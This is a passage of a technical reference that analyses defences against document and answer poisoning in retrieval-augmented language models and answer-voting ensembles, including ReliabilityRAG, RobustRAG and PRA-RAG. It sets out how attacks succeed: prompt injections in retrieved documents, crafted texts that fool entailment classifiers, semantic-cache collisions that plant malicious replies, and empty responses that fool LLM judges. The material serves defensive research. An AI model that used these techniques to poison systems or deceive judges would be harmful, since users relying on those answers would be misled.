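On a third view, an attacker can sometimes fool the program that compares answers, but the vote is safe if this happens rarely enough. The most developed form of this view is ReliabilityRAG, a defence Shen and colleagues built for language models that answer from retrieved documents. They proved a theorem that holds as long as errors don't exceed stated rates, and tested the defence against attacks.

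### The largest set without a contradiction

1. The language model answers the question from each document on its own. The program drops documents for which the model replies "I don't know".
2. An entailment classifier, a later version of the kind Kuhn and colleagues used, compares every pair of answers. If it gives "contradiction" a probability of at least 0.5, the program records a conflict between the two documents.
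3. The program finds the largest set of documents with no conflicts inside it, which graph theorists call a maximum independent set. If several sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, because an attacker will find it harder to get a page to the top of the search results than to the bottom.
4. The model reads the documents in that set together and writes the final answer.

The program finds the largest set by checking every subset of the answers. Thirteen answers have 8,192 subsets and 20 have about a million, which take milliseconds to check, but each further answer doubles the work. In a partition ensemble, members take the place of documents. Members have no search ranking, so the developer would need another fixed way to break ties.

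If the classifier makes no mistakes on honest answers, this rule withstands both attacks described earlier. A poisoned answer cannot create a conflict between two honest ones, so it cannot split them. In the vote of eight to five, the seven remaining honest A answers stay together whatever the corrupted member writes, and B can reach six at most. Bridging also fails, because although "A peak in the Karakoram" is compatible with both K2 and Broad Peak, those two contradict each other as answers to the question. The vague answer can join only one of them, making a set of four, which loses to the five Everest answers.

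### What a test for contradiction accepts

Clustering by mutual entailment separates honest answers that differ in detail. Testing for contradiction instead separates them only if they cannot both be right, so "In 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" stay together, as do the answers that recommend diluted bleach with gloves, with rinsing or with neither.

The drawback is that a malicious answer joins the winning set if it contradicts no honest answer, however many honest members there are. The earlier answer that adds ammonia to diluted bleach is an example.

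### The theorem and its two error rates

Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier, the program keeps exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half of all documents are corrupted. The honest documents don't conflict with each other and make up more than half of the total. A conflict-free set that includes a corrupted document can't include any honest ones, so it must be smaller.

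"Perfect" here requires every two honest answers to be compatible and every poisoned answer to contradict every honest one, which correct verdicts alone don't guarantee. An ensemble whose honest members split between Everest and K2 breaks the first condition. The answer with ammonia breaks the second, even though "no contradiction" is the correct verdict.

The main theorem allows for errors. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the classifier reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and the miss rate is the probability that it reports none between an honest answer and a poisoned one. Let *n* be the number of documents, k the number of corrupted ones and *m* = *n* − k the number of honest ones. The theorem requires that

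- k ≤ *n*/5,
- false-alarm rate < μ/*m*, and
- miss rate < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*em*),

where *e* is about 2.718, μ is a small constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is one between 0 and 1. If *n* is large enough, the largest set without conflicts then contains no corrupted document with probability at least 1 − e^(−O(*n*)). In other words, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the collection grows. The theorem assumes nothing about pairs of poisoned answers, and the proof takes the worst case, in which they never conflict.

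The constant μ sets the trade-off between how much of each error the theorem tolerates. For ten documents with two corrupted, *m* is 8. The limits below apply when δ is close to zero, and a larger δ lowers the limit on misses by up to half.

| μ | False alarms must stay below | Misses must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

Even if a classifier met these limits, the theorem would give no guarantee for ten documents, because one step of its proof needs at least 15 when μ is 0.25. The resulting bound stays weak well beyond that size. If false alarms are as frequent as the theorem allows, the proof limits the chance that they break up the honest set to e^(−μ(*m* − 1)/6). That is 75% for eight honest documents, and it does not fall below 5% until there are 73. By then, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.34%, because the allowed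 rate shrinks as the collection grows.

For small collections, Shen and colleagues rely on simulation, drawing 5,000 random sets of verdicts for each setting with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. The chance that a corrupted document entered any of the largest sets stayed near zero with up to about 3 corrupted documents out of 10, or 7 out of 20. A miss rate of 40% is always outside the theorem's conditions, so those conditions are stricter than necessary when errors are random.

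### Attacks on the whole system

In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten documents with a prompt injection, an instruction telling the model what to answer. The table shows results for two of their three models. The short-answer scores are the percentage of 100 news questions answered correctly. The long answers are 50 biographies, which GPT-4o graded out of 100.

| Task and model | Defence | No attack | Top document corrupted | Bottom document corrupted |
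|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, Mistral-7B | None | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Short answers, Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| Short answers, GPT-4o-mini | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| Short answers, GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | None | 73 | 66 | 12 |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 74 | 70 | 72 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o-mini | None | 81 | 66 | 10 |
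| Biographies, GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek and found similar protection. An injection in the top document succeeded on 74% of short questions without a defence and on 15% with ReliabilityRAG. Under the same attack, the factual accuracy of biographies was 25 out of 100 without the defence and 67 with it. Without an attack, the defence lowered that accuracy from 77 to 71.

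The biography results are the most encouraging for free text, though they may not be a hard test of the classifier. Two long honest texts have many chances to appear to conflict. If they overlapped on 20 facts and each had a 1% chance of appearing to conflict, the false-alarm rate would be 18%, far above the theorem's limits. The scores may have held up because the final biography needs only a few honest documents. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack texts were fairly short and that such classifiers, trained mostly on pairs of sentences, may struggle with texts of several paragraphs.

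Before larger attacks were tested, irrelevant documents were replaced with reworded relevant ones, so that every document contained the right answer. With four of ten documents then corrupted, Mistral-7B still got about 52% of the news questions right. In the original data, an average of only 26% of the documents for a news question contained the answer. If two documents in ten were poisoned there, only two or three of the uncorrupted ones might contain relevant information.

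This may be why *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker protection when two of ten documents were poisoned. Against an older attack whose documents state the false answer outright, ReliabilityRAG cut the success rate from 32% to 20%, from 76% to 65% and from 51% to 50% on three sets of questions. The paper's own attack uses documents that look harmless when read alone but mislead the model when it reads them together. It succeeded 83% to 90% of the time without a defence and 57% to 79% with ReliabilityRAG.

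That attack depends on the final step, in which the model reads the chosen documents together. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume that a document means the same thing whether it is read alone or with others. A partition ensemble can avoid the problem by returning one member's answer as written, without asking a model to combine several.

A further experiment by Shen and colleagues makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. They reversed each of the classifier's verdicts with a fixed probability. At a probability of one half, the verdicts carry no information about the answers, yet Mistral-7B still got 51% of the news questions right with the bottom document corrupted, compared with 12% without a defence. Most of the protection in that test therefore did not come from detecting contradictions. Random conflicts probably leave only a few documents in the largest set, so a single corrupted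 one often drops out by chance. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues replaced the classifier's output at random half the time in their own contradiction-based defence, accuracy with the bottom document corrupted was 78%, compared with 75% with the output intact.

### Random errors and chosen errors

The theorem limits the probability of an error on each pair of answers. Its proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, as Shen and colleagues state in an appendix. They need this assumption to show that many false alarms at once are unlikely and to multiply the probabilities of misses.

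The multiplication does most of the work. Take ten documents with two corrupted, μ = 0.25 and a miss rate of 20%. The proof asks how likely it is that a poisoned answer belongs to a set of six without conflicts. To sit there with five honest answers, it has to escape detection five times, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. There are 112 ways to pick one poisoned answer and five honest ones, so the total risk is at most 3.6%. (Sets containing both poisoned answers add almost nothing.)

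Now suppose both corrupted documents produce the same text, and the classifier confuses it with either all the honest answers or none of them. If the first case has a probability of 20%, the miss rate on each pair is still 20%, but the poisoned text now enters the largest set 20% of the time. Adding more honest documents would not reduce this risk.

Real errors are probably closer to this second case. Honest answers to the same question resemble one another, so a text vague enough not to contradict "Mount Everest" is unlikely to contradict "Everest is the highest". The attacker also chooses the text, so an average miss rate does not limit the risk. If 30% of candidate texts fool the classifier and the attacker can test them privately, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of finding at least one that works.

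Shen and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that an attacker who wants the system to give a particular false answer has to write something that diverges from the honest answers, which the classifier can detect. This is a good argument for questions with one short answer, since nobody can promote K2 as the highest mountain without contradicting the answer "Everest". It is weaker when the attacker only wants to add something to an answer. One goal they mention is getting the attacker's product into an AI-written search summary, and adding a car to a list of recommended cars need not contradict anyone else's list.

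They also cite the classifier's accuracy of 70.2% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers, as a sign of strong robustness. If the remaining 29.8% were the miss rate, the theorem's conditions would require a false-alarm rate below about 0.8% for ten documents with two corrupted. On ordinary sentence pairs, the classifier is wrong about 9% of the time. Neither figure measures exactly what the theorem needs, because both count confusions among all three labels, but they give little reason to think its conditions hold. The model's Hugging Face card lists ANLI among the datasets used to fine-tune it, so the score may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar tricks.

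Newer models make fewer errors. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), Gemma-4-31B-it judged explanations written to look as if they resolved a contradiction when they did not, and it erred only about 2% to 6% of the time. A lower error rate means an attacker needs more attempts, but at 6%, 50 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

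Shen and colleagues tried one attack aimed at the classifier. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the poisoned document makes the model answer "A or B", which the classifier rarely treats as contradicting A. They tested this on a version of ReliabilityRAG for 50 documents, which compares answers from 20 random samples of two documents each. When the top document was corrupted, the new wording put it in the final selection for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model that read the selected documents usually settled on A. A voting system that shows the user one text from the winning set would have no later step to correct an "A or B" answer.

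The random sampling in this version is a safer use of probability because the defender, not the attacker, makes the draws. If corrupted documents carry 10% of the total weight, a sample of two is clean 81% of the time, and the probability that at least half of the 20 samples are clean is at least 97.9%. Shen and colleagues present this as the probability of a robust answer, but that is true only if the next step always rejects the answers from the corrupted samples, which again depends on the classifier.

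### Counting the sets that could win

A developer can get a guarantee from the same rule without assuming any error rate. The argument, which is original to this reference, requires only that the classifier is deterministic and that its output for two answers depends on nothing but their texts.

Suppose the largest set without conflicts has *s* members, and the attacker then changes up to k answers.

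1. At least *s* − k members of the old set are unchanged, and they are still compatible with one another. The new winning set is therefore at least that large.
2. At most k answers in the new winning set are poisoned, so at least *s* − 2k of them are unchanged.
3. Those unchanged answers were already compatible before the attack. The developer can list every compatible set of *s* − 2k answers in the original vote. If all of them consist only of Everest answers, every unchanged answer in the new winning set names Everest.

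In the vote with eight answers for Everest, three for K2, one for Kilimanjaro and one for Mont Blanc, *s* is 8. To certify the result against two changes, the developer looks for compatible sets of four answers. If the classifier is right about every pair, only Everest answers can form such a set, so the result is certified, as it would be if the votes were labels.

Errors on honest answers change the list of sets, so the developer sees their effect directly. A single false alarm between two Everest answers reduces *s* to 7, and the three K2 answers are then enough to undo the certificate for two changes, but not the certificate for one. A single miss between an Everest answer and a K2 answer does no damage, because the other answers keep the two groups apart.

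This guarantee covers every text an attacker could write, including one that contradicts nothing. Such a text can still be in the winning set, which may contain up to k poisoned answers, so the developer needs the stricter test described earlier to choose which answer the user sees.

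## The view that votes on groups should be replaced by keyword counts or a central answer

Some designs summarize all the answers, for example with a list of common words or a central answer, instead of sorting them into groups. They choose a summary that any single member can change only a little.

The median of a list of numbers has this property. In the earlier vote on the height of Everest, five of 13 members gave 8,611 metres, four gave 8,849, one gave about 8,850 and three gave roughly 8,900. With greedy clustering, the winner depended on which answer came first. The median is the seventh number in order of size, which is 8,849 whatever order the answers arrive in. A corrupted member that answers "a million metres" can raise the average by more than 76,000 metres, but no single changed answer can move the median. An attacker must change two answers to lower it to 8,611.

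Sentences can't be ranked by size, so they need a different kind of summary. Privacy researchers faced the same problem, because a private summary must hardly change when one person's data changes. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed either counting words across the answers or averaging the answers' embeddings and turning the average back into a sentence. Defences against poisoning use similar ideas. The calculations for partition ensembles in this section are original to this reference.

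### Counting keywords

Xiang and colleagues built a defence called RobustRAG for models that answer from retrieved passages. One version of it counts keywords.

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the program drops any reply of "I don't know".
2. The program extracts the keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
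3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is a fifth of the number of answers, up to a maximum of three.
4. It sorts these keywords alphabetically and asks the model to answer the question from them, without the passages.

When keywords are counted, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" each add one to the count for "Everest", and no other answer can lower that count. A corrupted answer therefore cannot split the honest votes. It can contain many keywords, but it raises the count of each by only one.

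The certificate depends on which keywords the attacker can control. In the main setting, each passage the attacker inserts pushes a low-ranked one out of the search results. The developer counts the keywords in the answers from the passages that are sure to remain. For example, the attacker might control one of three passages when the threshold is two and the two remaining answers are "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest".

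- "Everest" already has a count of two, which the attacker cannot lower, so it is always on the list.
- "Fuji" has a count of zero. The attacker can raise it to one, so it is never on the list.
- "Mount" and "highest" each have a count of one, so the attacker decides whether they are on the list.

This leaves four possible lists: "Everest" alone, with either of the other words, or with both. The developer runs the model on all four. If every reply names Everest, no inserted passage can prevent the system from naming it. (The full procedure repeats this for the case in which the attacker's passage produces "I don't know", since that can change the threshold.)

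Each additional word under the attacker's control doubles the number of lists. Xiang and colleagues treat a question as uncertified if it has more than 15 such words, because 15 already give 32,768 lists. When the procedure finishes, it produces every reply the user could see, whereas a certificate for a class does not establish which text from the class the system shows.

### Keyword counts in a partition ensemble

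A data poisoner replaces honest answers instead of adding new ones, so they can lower a count as well as raise it. With *k* corrupted members, a count of *c* can fall anywhere from *c* − *k* to *c* + *k*. The table applies this to the 13 members voting on the highest mountain, with two corrupted and a threshold of six. It assumes that all eight Everest answers use the word "Everest" and that six members use the word "highest".

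| Keyword | Count before the attack | Possible counts after it | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 8 | 6 to 10 | Always |
| highest | 6 | 4 to 8 | The attacker decides |
| K2 | 3 | 1 to 5 | Never |
| Kilimanjaro | 1 | 0 to 3 | Never |
| Fuji | 0 | 0 to 2 | Never |

In general, a threshold above *b* + k and no higher than *a* − k keeps the winner on the list and the runner-up off it. Such a threshold exists exactly when *a* − *b* is at least 2k + 1, so the margin rule applies here too.

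However, the developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the answers. With Xiang and colleagues' thresholds, K2's three votes would put it on the list, and the model would have to choose between two mountains. Members who write "Sagarmatha" do not add to the count for "Everest", so different names for the same thing still weaken the certificate.

### Accuracy and lost information

In 2024, Xiang and colleagues tested keyword counting with Mistral-7B on 100 news questions from RealtimeQA. Without an attack, the system answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the same model without the defence. The certificate guaranteed correct answers to 38% of the questions if an attacker inserted one passage among ten. Accuracy was 72% under the two attacks they tried, so accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 38% and 72%.

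The 38% figure was measured on questions with known answers. For a new question, the developer can list every possible reply but cannot check which ones are true.

The threshold offers little protection when few passages contain an answer. If only five replies remain after the program drops every "I don't know", a threshold of one fifth is one reply, so a single mention puts "Fuji" on the list. This may be why attack success varied so much between question sets when Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, tested RobustRAG with one poisoned document among ten. The attacks succeeded 3% to 13% of the time on MS-MARCO, a set of search questions, but 19% to 40% on HotpotQA, where an answer often requires facts from several documents. A partition ensemble avoids this weakness if every member has to answer.

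Keyword counting reduces the quality of long answers much more than that of short ones. In the biography test by Shen and colleagues, undefended systems scored 73 to 81 out of 100 without an attack, while RobustRAG scored 56 to 61. Shen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to "significant information loss". A prompt injection lowered RobustRAG's scores by at most about four points, so the defence worked, but its biographies were already poor.

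The list records which words were common but not how they were connected. Even if the attacker does nothing and every honest member writes "never mix bleach with ammonia", the list may read "ammonia, bleach, mix, never". The model then has to work out what "never" applied to. If the program discards "never" as uninformative, nothing on the list shows that the sentence was a warning.

For longer answers, Xiang and colleagues have the model read each passage separately, then add up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. Each probability is at most one, so an inserted passage can add at most one to a token's total. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the method uses the token that the model would choose without any passages. In their biography test, this scored 71, against 65 for keywords and 78 without a defence. Like Ghitu and Wicker's token vote, it would require all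 the members of an ensemble to generate their answers together, one token at a time.

### Counting matches

A program can also keep the pairwise test but drop the grouping rule. It counts how many other answers match each answer, then shows the user the answer with the most matches.

In the vote with eight answers for Everest, three for K2, one for Kilimanjaro and one for Mont Blanc, a test that makes no mistakes on honest answers finds seven matches for each Everest answer and two for each K2 answer. The attacker then corrupts two of the Everest answers.

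1. Each corrupted answer can add or remove at most one match for any honest answer.
2. The six honest Everest answers therefore keep at least five matches each.
3. The K2 answers rise to four at most, so none of them can win.

If the margin is at least 2k + 1, an honest answer from the leading side always has more matches than an honest answer from any other side, regardless of how the poisoned answers are worded or what order the answers come in.

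No such limit applies to a poisoned answer's own count, because the attacker writes its text and can change all of its matches at once. If the test accepts entailment in either direction, the earlier poisoned answer "a mountain in Asia" wins with ten matches, while each honest Everest answer has seven.

A distance between texts can supply the missing limit if it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from X to Z is never longer than going through Y. Suppose two answers match when they are at most *t* apart, and every Everest answer is more than 2*t* from every K2 answer. Then no text can match both an Everest answer and a K2 answer. With two corrupted members, a poisoned answer close to K2 has at most four matches, three honest and one poisoned, and loses. A poisoned answer close to Everest can still win, but only if it is within *t* of an honest Everest answer, and therefore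 within 2*t* of all of them.

*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows that the angle between two embeddings obeys the triangle inequality, while one minus their cosine similarity need not. For three embeddings in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the second measure is 0.13 for each 30-degree step but 0.5 for the full 60 degrees, which is more than the two steps combined. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) restates the rule for angles in terms of cosines. A program can therefore keep its cosine threshold, as long as the proof adds angles. An entailment classifier outputs only a label for each pair, so there is no comparable limit on how many answers a vague text can match.

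### The smallest ball that holds a majority

Counting matches requires the developer to choose *t* in advance. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) describes a method that does not require *t*. It is designed to protect a model against small changes to its input, such as slight alterations to a photograph. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and looks for the smallest ball (everything within a given distance of a centre) that contains at least half of the outputs. It then returns the centre of that ball.

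The proof relies on the fact that two majorities of the same group must overlap. For 13 answers, of which the attacker can change k, it goes like this:

1. Before the attack, the centre is *z*. Let *R* be the distance from *z* within which at least 7 + k answers lie.
2. The attacker changes at most k answers, so at least seven unchanged ones still lie within *R* of *z*.
3. After the attack, the smallest ball holding seven answers has a new centre, *z*′. Its radius is at most *R*, because the ball of radius *R* around *z* still holds seven.
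4. Seven and seven make 14, but there are only 13 answers, so at least one answer lies in both balls.
5. That answer is within *R* of *z* and within *R* of *z*′. By the triangle inequality, the two centres are at most 2*R* apart.

Finding the exact centre can be very slow, so in practice Kumar and Goldstein choose the best centre from among the outputs, which raises the bound to 3*R*. A voting system would do the same, because the user needs to see an actual answer rather than a point between answers.

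The rule is older than its use in machine learning security. *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) traces the idea to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin and proves a similar bound, which is that if more than half of the points lie within ε of a target, the chosen point lies within 3ε of it. *Robust and Scalable Bayes via a Median of Subset Posterior Measures* (2014) applies such medians to results computed from separate parts of a dataset, much as a partition ensemble would, but its results are probability distributions, not sentences.

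In the vote with eight Everest answers, the bound is useful for only one change. With k = 1, the ball has to hold eight answers, and the Everest answers can fill it. With k = 2, it has to hold nine, so it must include an answer that names another mountain, and the bound no longer rules out K2. A vote over labels would be safe against two changes. The central answer does worse because it needs a majority of all the answers, while a label only has to beat the runner-up.

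The central answer can also be chosen using other distances. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) studies the item with the smallest total distance to all the others. If fewer than half of the items are corrupt and the distance obeys the triangle inequality and the other standard conditions, the corrupt items can move this item only a limited distance. String edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, normally meets those conditions. It also needs no embedding model that an attacker could poison. But it puts "use bleach" very near "never use bleach" and "Mount Everest" far from "Sagarmatha".

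### PRA-RAG and its certified deviation

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies Kumar and Goldstein's rule to retrieved passages. By default, the program retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 subsets of three. It joins the three embeddings in each subset end to end into one vector and measures the angles between these vectors. It then picks the subset whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball that holds more than half of the vectors. It averages the three embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question, and passes the average to the language model as context.

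The method requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. If one passage is corrupt, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, which is enough, but if two are corrupt, only 20 are. Forming subsets therefore makes a clean majority harder to keep, since individual passages would still have one with three of the eight corrupt.

Tan and colleagues describe their main test as 20% poisoning, but they round down, so it means one passage in eight. With Mistral-7B and an attack that plants passages supporting a false answer, they report these results:

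| Questions | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG keywords | Attack success, PRA-RAG | Accuracy under attack, RobustRAG keywords | Accuracy under attack, PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46% | 9% | 1% | 66% | 62% |
| MS-MARCO | 18% | 12% | 1% | 66% | 63% |
| HotpotQA | 48% | 24% | 3% | 56% | 37% |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks than keyword counting but produced fewer correct answers. Its attack success rate was at most 9% across six language models and four attacks.

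The certificate is much weaker than these results. It limits the central vector's movement to three times a radius. For Mistral-7B under attack, the average limit ranges from 1.21 to 1.55 radians (69 to 89 degrees). Embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the poisoned result can point in an almost unrelated direction and still satisfy the guarantee. For Vicuna-7B, the average limit reaches 2.34 radians (134 degrees). By comparison, the earlier cosine threshold of 0.9 allows only about 26 degrees between matching texts.

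The limits are so wide partly because the radius has to allow for poisoned subsets. With one corrupt passage in eight, the ball must contain 50 of the 56 subsets. Only 35 subsets are clean, so the ball must also contain at least 15 that include the corrupt passage. The program then triples the ball's radius.

Tan and colleagues also report limits for 20 passages with four of them poisoned. Just under half of the subsets of three (560 of 1,140) are then clean, so the method's condition fails. The attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the defence evidently works in cases that its proof does not cover.

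The averaging step probably explains some of this. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the text of the three chosen passages instead of their averaged embedding, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 1% to 9%. But the theorem is about the long joined vectors, not the average that the model receives.

Tan and colleagues' description of the attacker says they do not assume strict geometric separability between clean and poisoned passages. For the proof, however, they assume in an appendix that most clean subsets lie inside a ball and that every subset containing a poisoned passage lies outside it by some margin. The limit on movement needs only the triangle inequality and overlapping majorities, but the claim that the chosen subset is clean also needs this separation. A passage that repeats honest text with a small harmful addition may well violate it.

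PRA-RAG combines passages before the model writes anything, so a partition ensemble cannot use it unchanged. The ensemble would have to find the central answer among its members' answers instead. It would then have no reason to form subsets, and it would have to show the user one member's text because users cannot read an averaged embedding.

### A theorem that needs a distant outlier

Quan and colleagues' defence, RAGSentinel, also relies on finding a centre. It measures how much each document shifts the internal state of a separate encoder model, subtracts the average shift, and discards documents far from the consensus of the rest. With one poisoned document among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. With four or five poisoned documents, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

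Their theorem guarantees a completely clean selection if poisoned documents are in the minority and lie far enough from the honest ones. After the program subtracts the average from each of the ten vectors, they add up to zero, so the average of the nine honest vectors is one ninth as long as the poisoned vector. The theorem requires that average to be longer than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest vectors, so the poisoned vector must be more than 11 times as long as that distance.

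The theorem does not cover an attacker who stays closer than this. Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the whole method, and the success rate on HotpotQA rose only to 11%. But those attackers could not query the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave the case where attackers can query it as an open problem.

### Closeness and sameness of meaning

A central answer and a fixed set of classes have related guarantees. Suppose the distance between two answers is zero if they belong to the same class and one otherwise. If a class has at least 7 + k of the 13 votes, *R* is zero, so the central answer can shift by at most 2*R* = 0 and stays in the same class. With a tolerance of zero, the triangle inequality amounts to transitivity. If the tolerance is larger, the distances add up, as they do along a chain of links, and the certificate guarantees only that the new central answer is close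 to the old one.

Texts that are close in an embedding can still differ in meaning. "Take one tablet a day" and "take ten tablets a day" are almost identical in wording, so an embedding model could easily place them closer together than two honest answers that give the same dose in different words. Any ball large enough to hold the honest answers would then also be large enough to include the overdose, which could even be its centre. The ball has to be larger when the honest answers vary more.

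A guarantee that the output will stay close to the original is more useful when the output is a quantity or a position. In one of Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, the output was a box drawn around a face, and they could guarantee that the box would still overlap the original by at least 80% after an attack, which is probably all the user needs. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, similarly take a median of the scores that evaluators give to answers, not of the answers themselves.

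For a question with a numerical answer, a developer could extract the number from each member's text with a fixed rule and take the median. If at least 7 + k of 13 members put the height of Everest between 8,840 and 8,860 metres, an attacker who corrupts k members cannot move the median outside that range.

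## Can a poisoner produce text that fools the clusterer?

The splitting and merging attacks described earlier assume that an attacker can write a text that the clusterer will match to any honest answers the attacker chooses, whatever the text says. If nobody can do this, a vote over meanings may be much safer in practice than in the worst case. A clusterer's ordinary error rate doesn't show whether an attacker can fool it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy, but none of those answers were written to fool the clusterer.

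### Unrelated texts that pass as paraphrases

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) looked for semantic collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model judges to mean the same. Two of their targets were classifiers that read a pair of sentences together and decide whether they are paraphrases, much as Kuhn and colleagues' classifier decides whether one answer entails another. Song and colleagues had full access to the classifiers' weights and used them to search for words that would raise the paraphrase score. They excluded the target sentence's content words and the words most similar to it from the search.

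On questions from Quora, the classifier accepted 97% of the crafted texts as paraphrases, with 97% confidence on average. Genuine paraphrases scored about 90%. One text accepted as a paraphrase of a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer began "Pay off your mortgage" and continued with mostly disconnected words. A crafted text can therefore carry a message, but a human reader would notice at once that something was wrong.

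A filter can often detect nonsensical crafted texts too, because they have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. A threshold strict enough to remove 90% of the crafted texts removed none of the genuine sentences in either paraphrase dataset. Song and colleagues then made the search favour fluent wording. The classifiers still accepted 89% of the resulting texts on one dataset and 99% on the other, but removing 90% of these texts also removed about 20% of the genuine sentences in the first dataset and 95% in the second.

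A voting system can use such a filter without weakening its proof as long as the filter checks each answer separately, because a poisoned answer then can't affect whether an honest one passes. The filter may also discard honest votes, however, and one that discards 95% of them would leave very few to count.

The crafted texts worked poorly on classifiers other than the one they were written for. About 65% of the nonsense texts written for one BERT model also fooled another BERT model trained from a different random seed, but none fooled RoBERTa, a closely related model. This does little to protect a clusterer built on a public classifier, because the attacker can download that classifier and attack it directly.

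### Collisions in embedding models

Semantic caches, like embedding-based clusterers, apply a similarity threshold, but they do it to save computation. They store a language model's replies and, when a new question is similar enough to an old one, return the old reply instead of running the model again.

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a cache that reuses a stored reply when a new prompt's embedding is close enough to an earlier one's. The attacker submits a malicious prompt with extra text that brings its embedding close to that of a harmless question. The cache stores the reply and returns it to a user who later asks the harmless question. The attacker cannot see the cache's embedding model or threshold, so they craft the extra text using a public embedding model and infer from response times whether the cache has reused a reply.

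With a similarity threshold of 0.8 and 50 ordinary questions, the cache returned the planted reply about 86% of the time, and 81% to 83% of the questions produced the injected behaviour. Amazon's commercial caching service returned the planted reply 81% of the time, and Microsoft's did so 88% of the time. This is good evidence that a malicious answer could join the winning group in a vote under the first-member rule, which requires it to match only one honest answer.

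The attack's success depended on how well the attacker guessed the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues tested four small public models. The attack worked 92% to 94% of the time when the attacker crafted the text on the same model that the cache used, 79% to 87% between two models with similar training, and only 50% to 60% between less similar ones. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also found weaker transfer between embedding models and suggests that an attacker probably needs a good guess at the target's design. By contrast, *Led to Mislead* (2026) reports strong transfer to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a newer model, though it measured how far a text rose in search results, not whether two texts matched.

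A poisoner may not find it hard to guess which embedding model the clusterer uses. *SecInfer* (2025), a defence against prompt injection, clusters free-text responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the four models that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

They also tried to defend the cache by adding a secret string to every text before computing its embedding. This made the cache return the planted reply less often, by at most 21 percentage points, and reduced the injected behaviour by at most 25 points, but more than half of the attempts still worked. A voting system could draw a new secret string after the members have answered, so that the attacker could not prepare for it, but these results suggest that the benefit would be modest. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 reduced the attack's success rate only gradually. Giving every user a separate cache stops one user from attacking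 another, but a vote has no equivalent because it has to compare answers from different members.

### Whether tolerance for rewording makes collisions unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues argue that these collisions are inherent in the design. An embedding has to place two wordings of the same question close together, and this smoothness lets an attacker move a text towards its target a few words at a time. Cryptographic hash functions resist collisions partly because a tiny change to the input changes the output unpredictably, so an attacker cannot approach a target step by step.

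The argument is a good explanation of why the search succeeds, but it doesn't prove that every test of meaning must fail. A test that accepted all rewordings and nothing else would be both tolerant and secure. The paper's formal result is also much weaker than the argument. Suppose a stored reply is right for 5% of questions and the cache returns it for 8%. At least 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%, of those uses must be wrong. If the cache returned the reply for only 4% of questions, the formula would give a negative number, which wouldn't guarantee any wrong uses. The result also doesn't measure how easily an attacker can find a collision.

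### Language models as judges of sameness

Some clusterers use a general-purpose language model to check whether two answers agree. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar task, in which a judge model receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and classifies the response by whether its answer matches the reference. The ten test responses contained no answer, only a blank space, a punctuation mark, or an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The standard prompt included an instruction to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

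The table shows how often the judges nevertheless accepted these responses on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average over all responses and question sets | Highest for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
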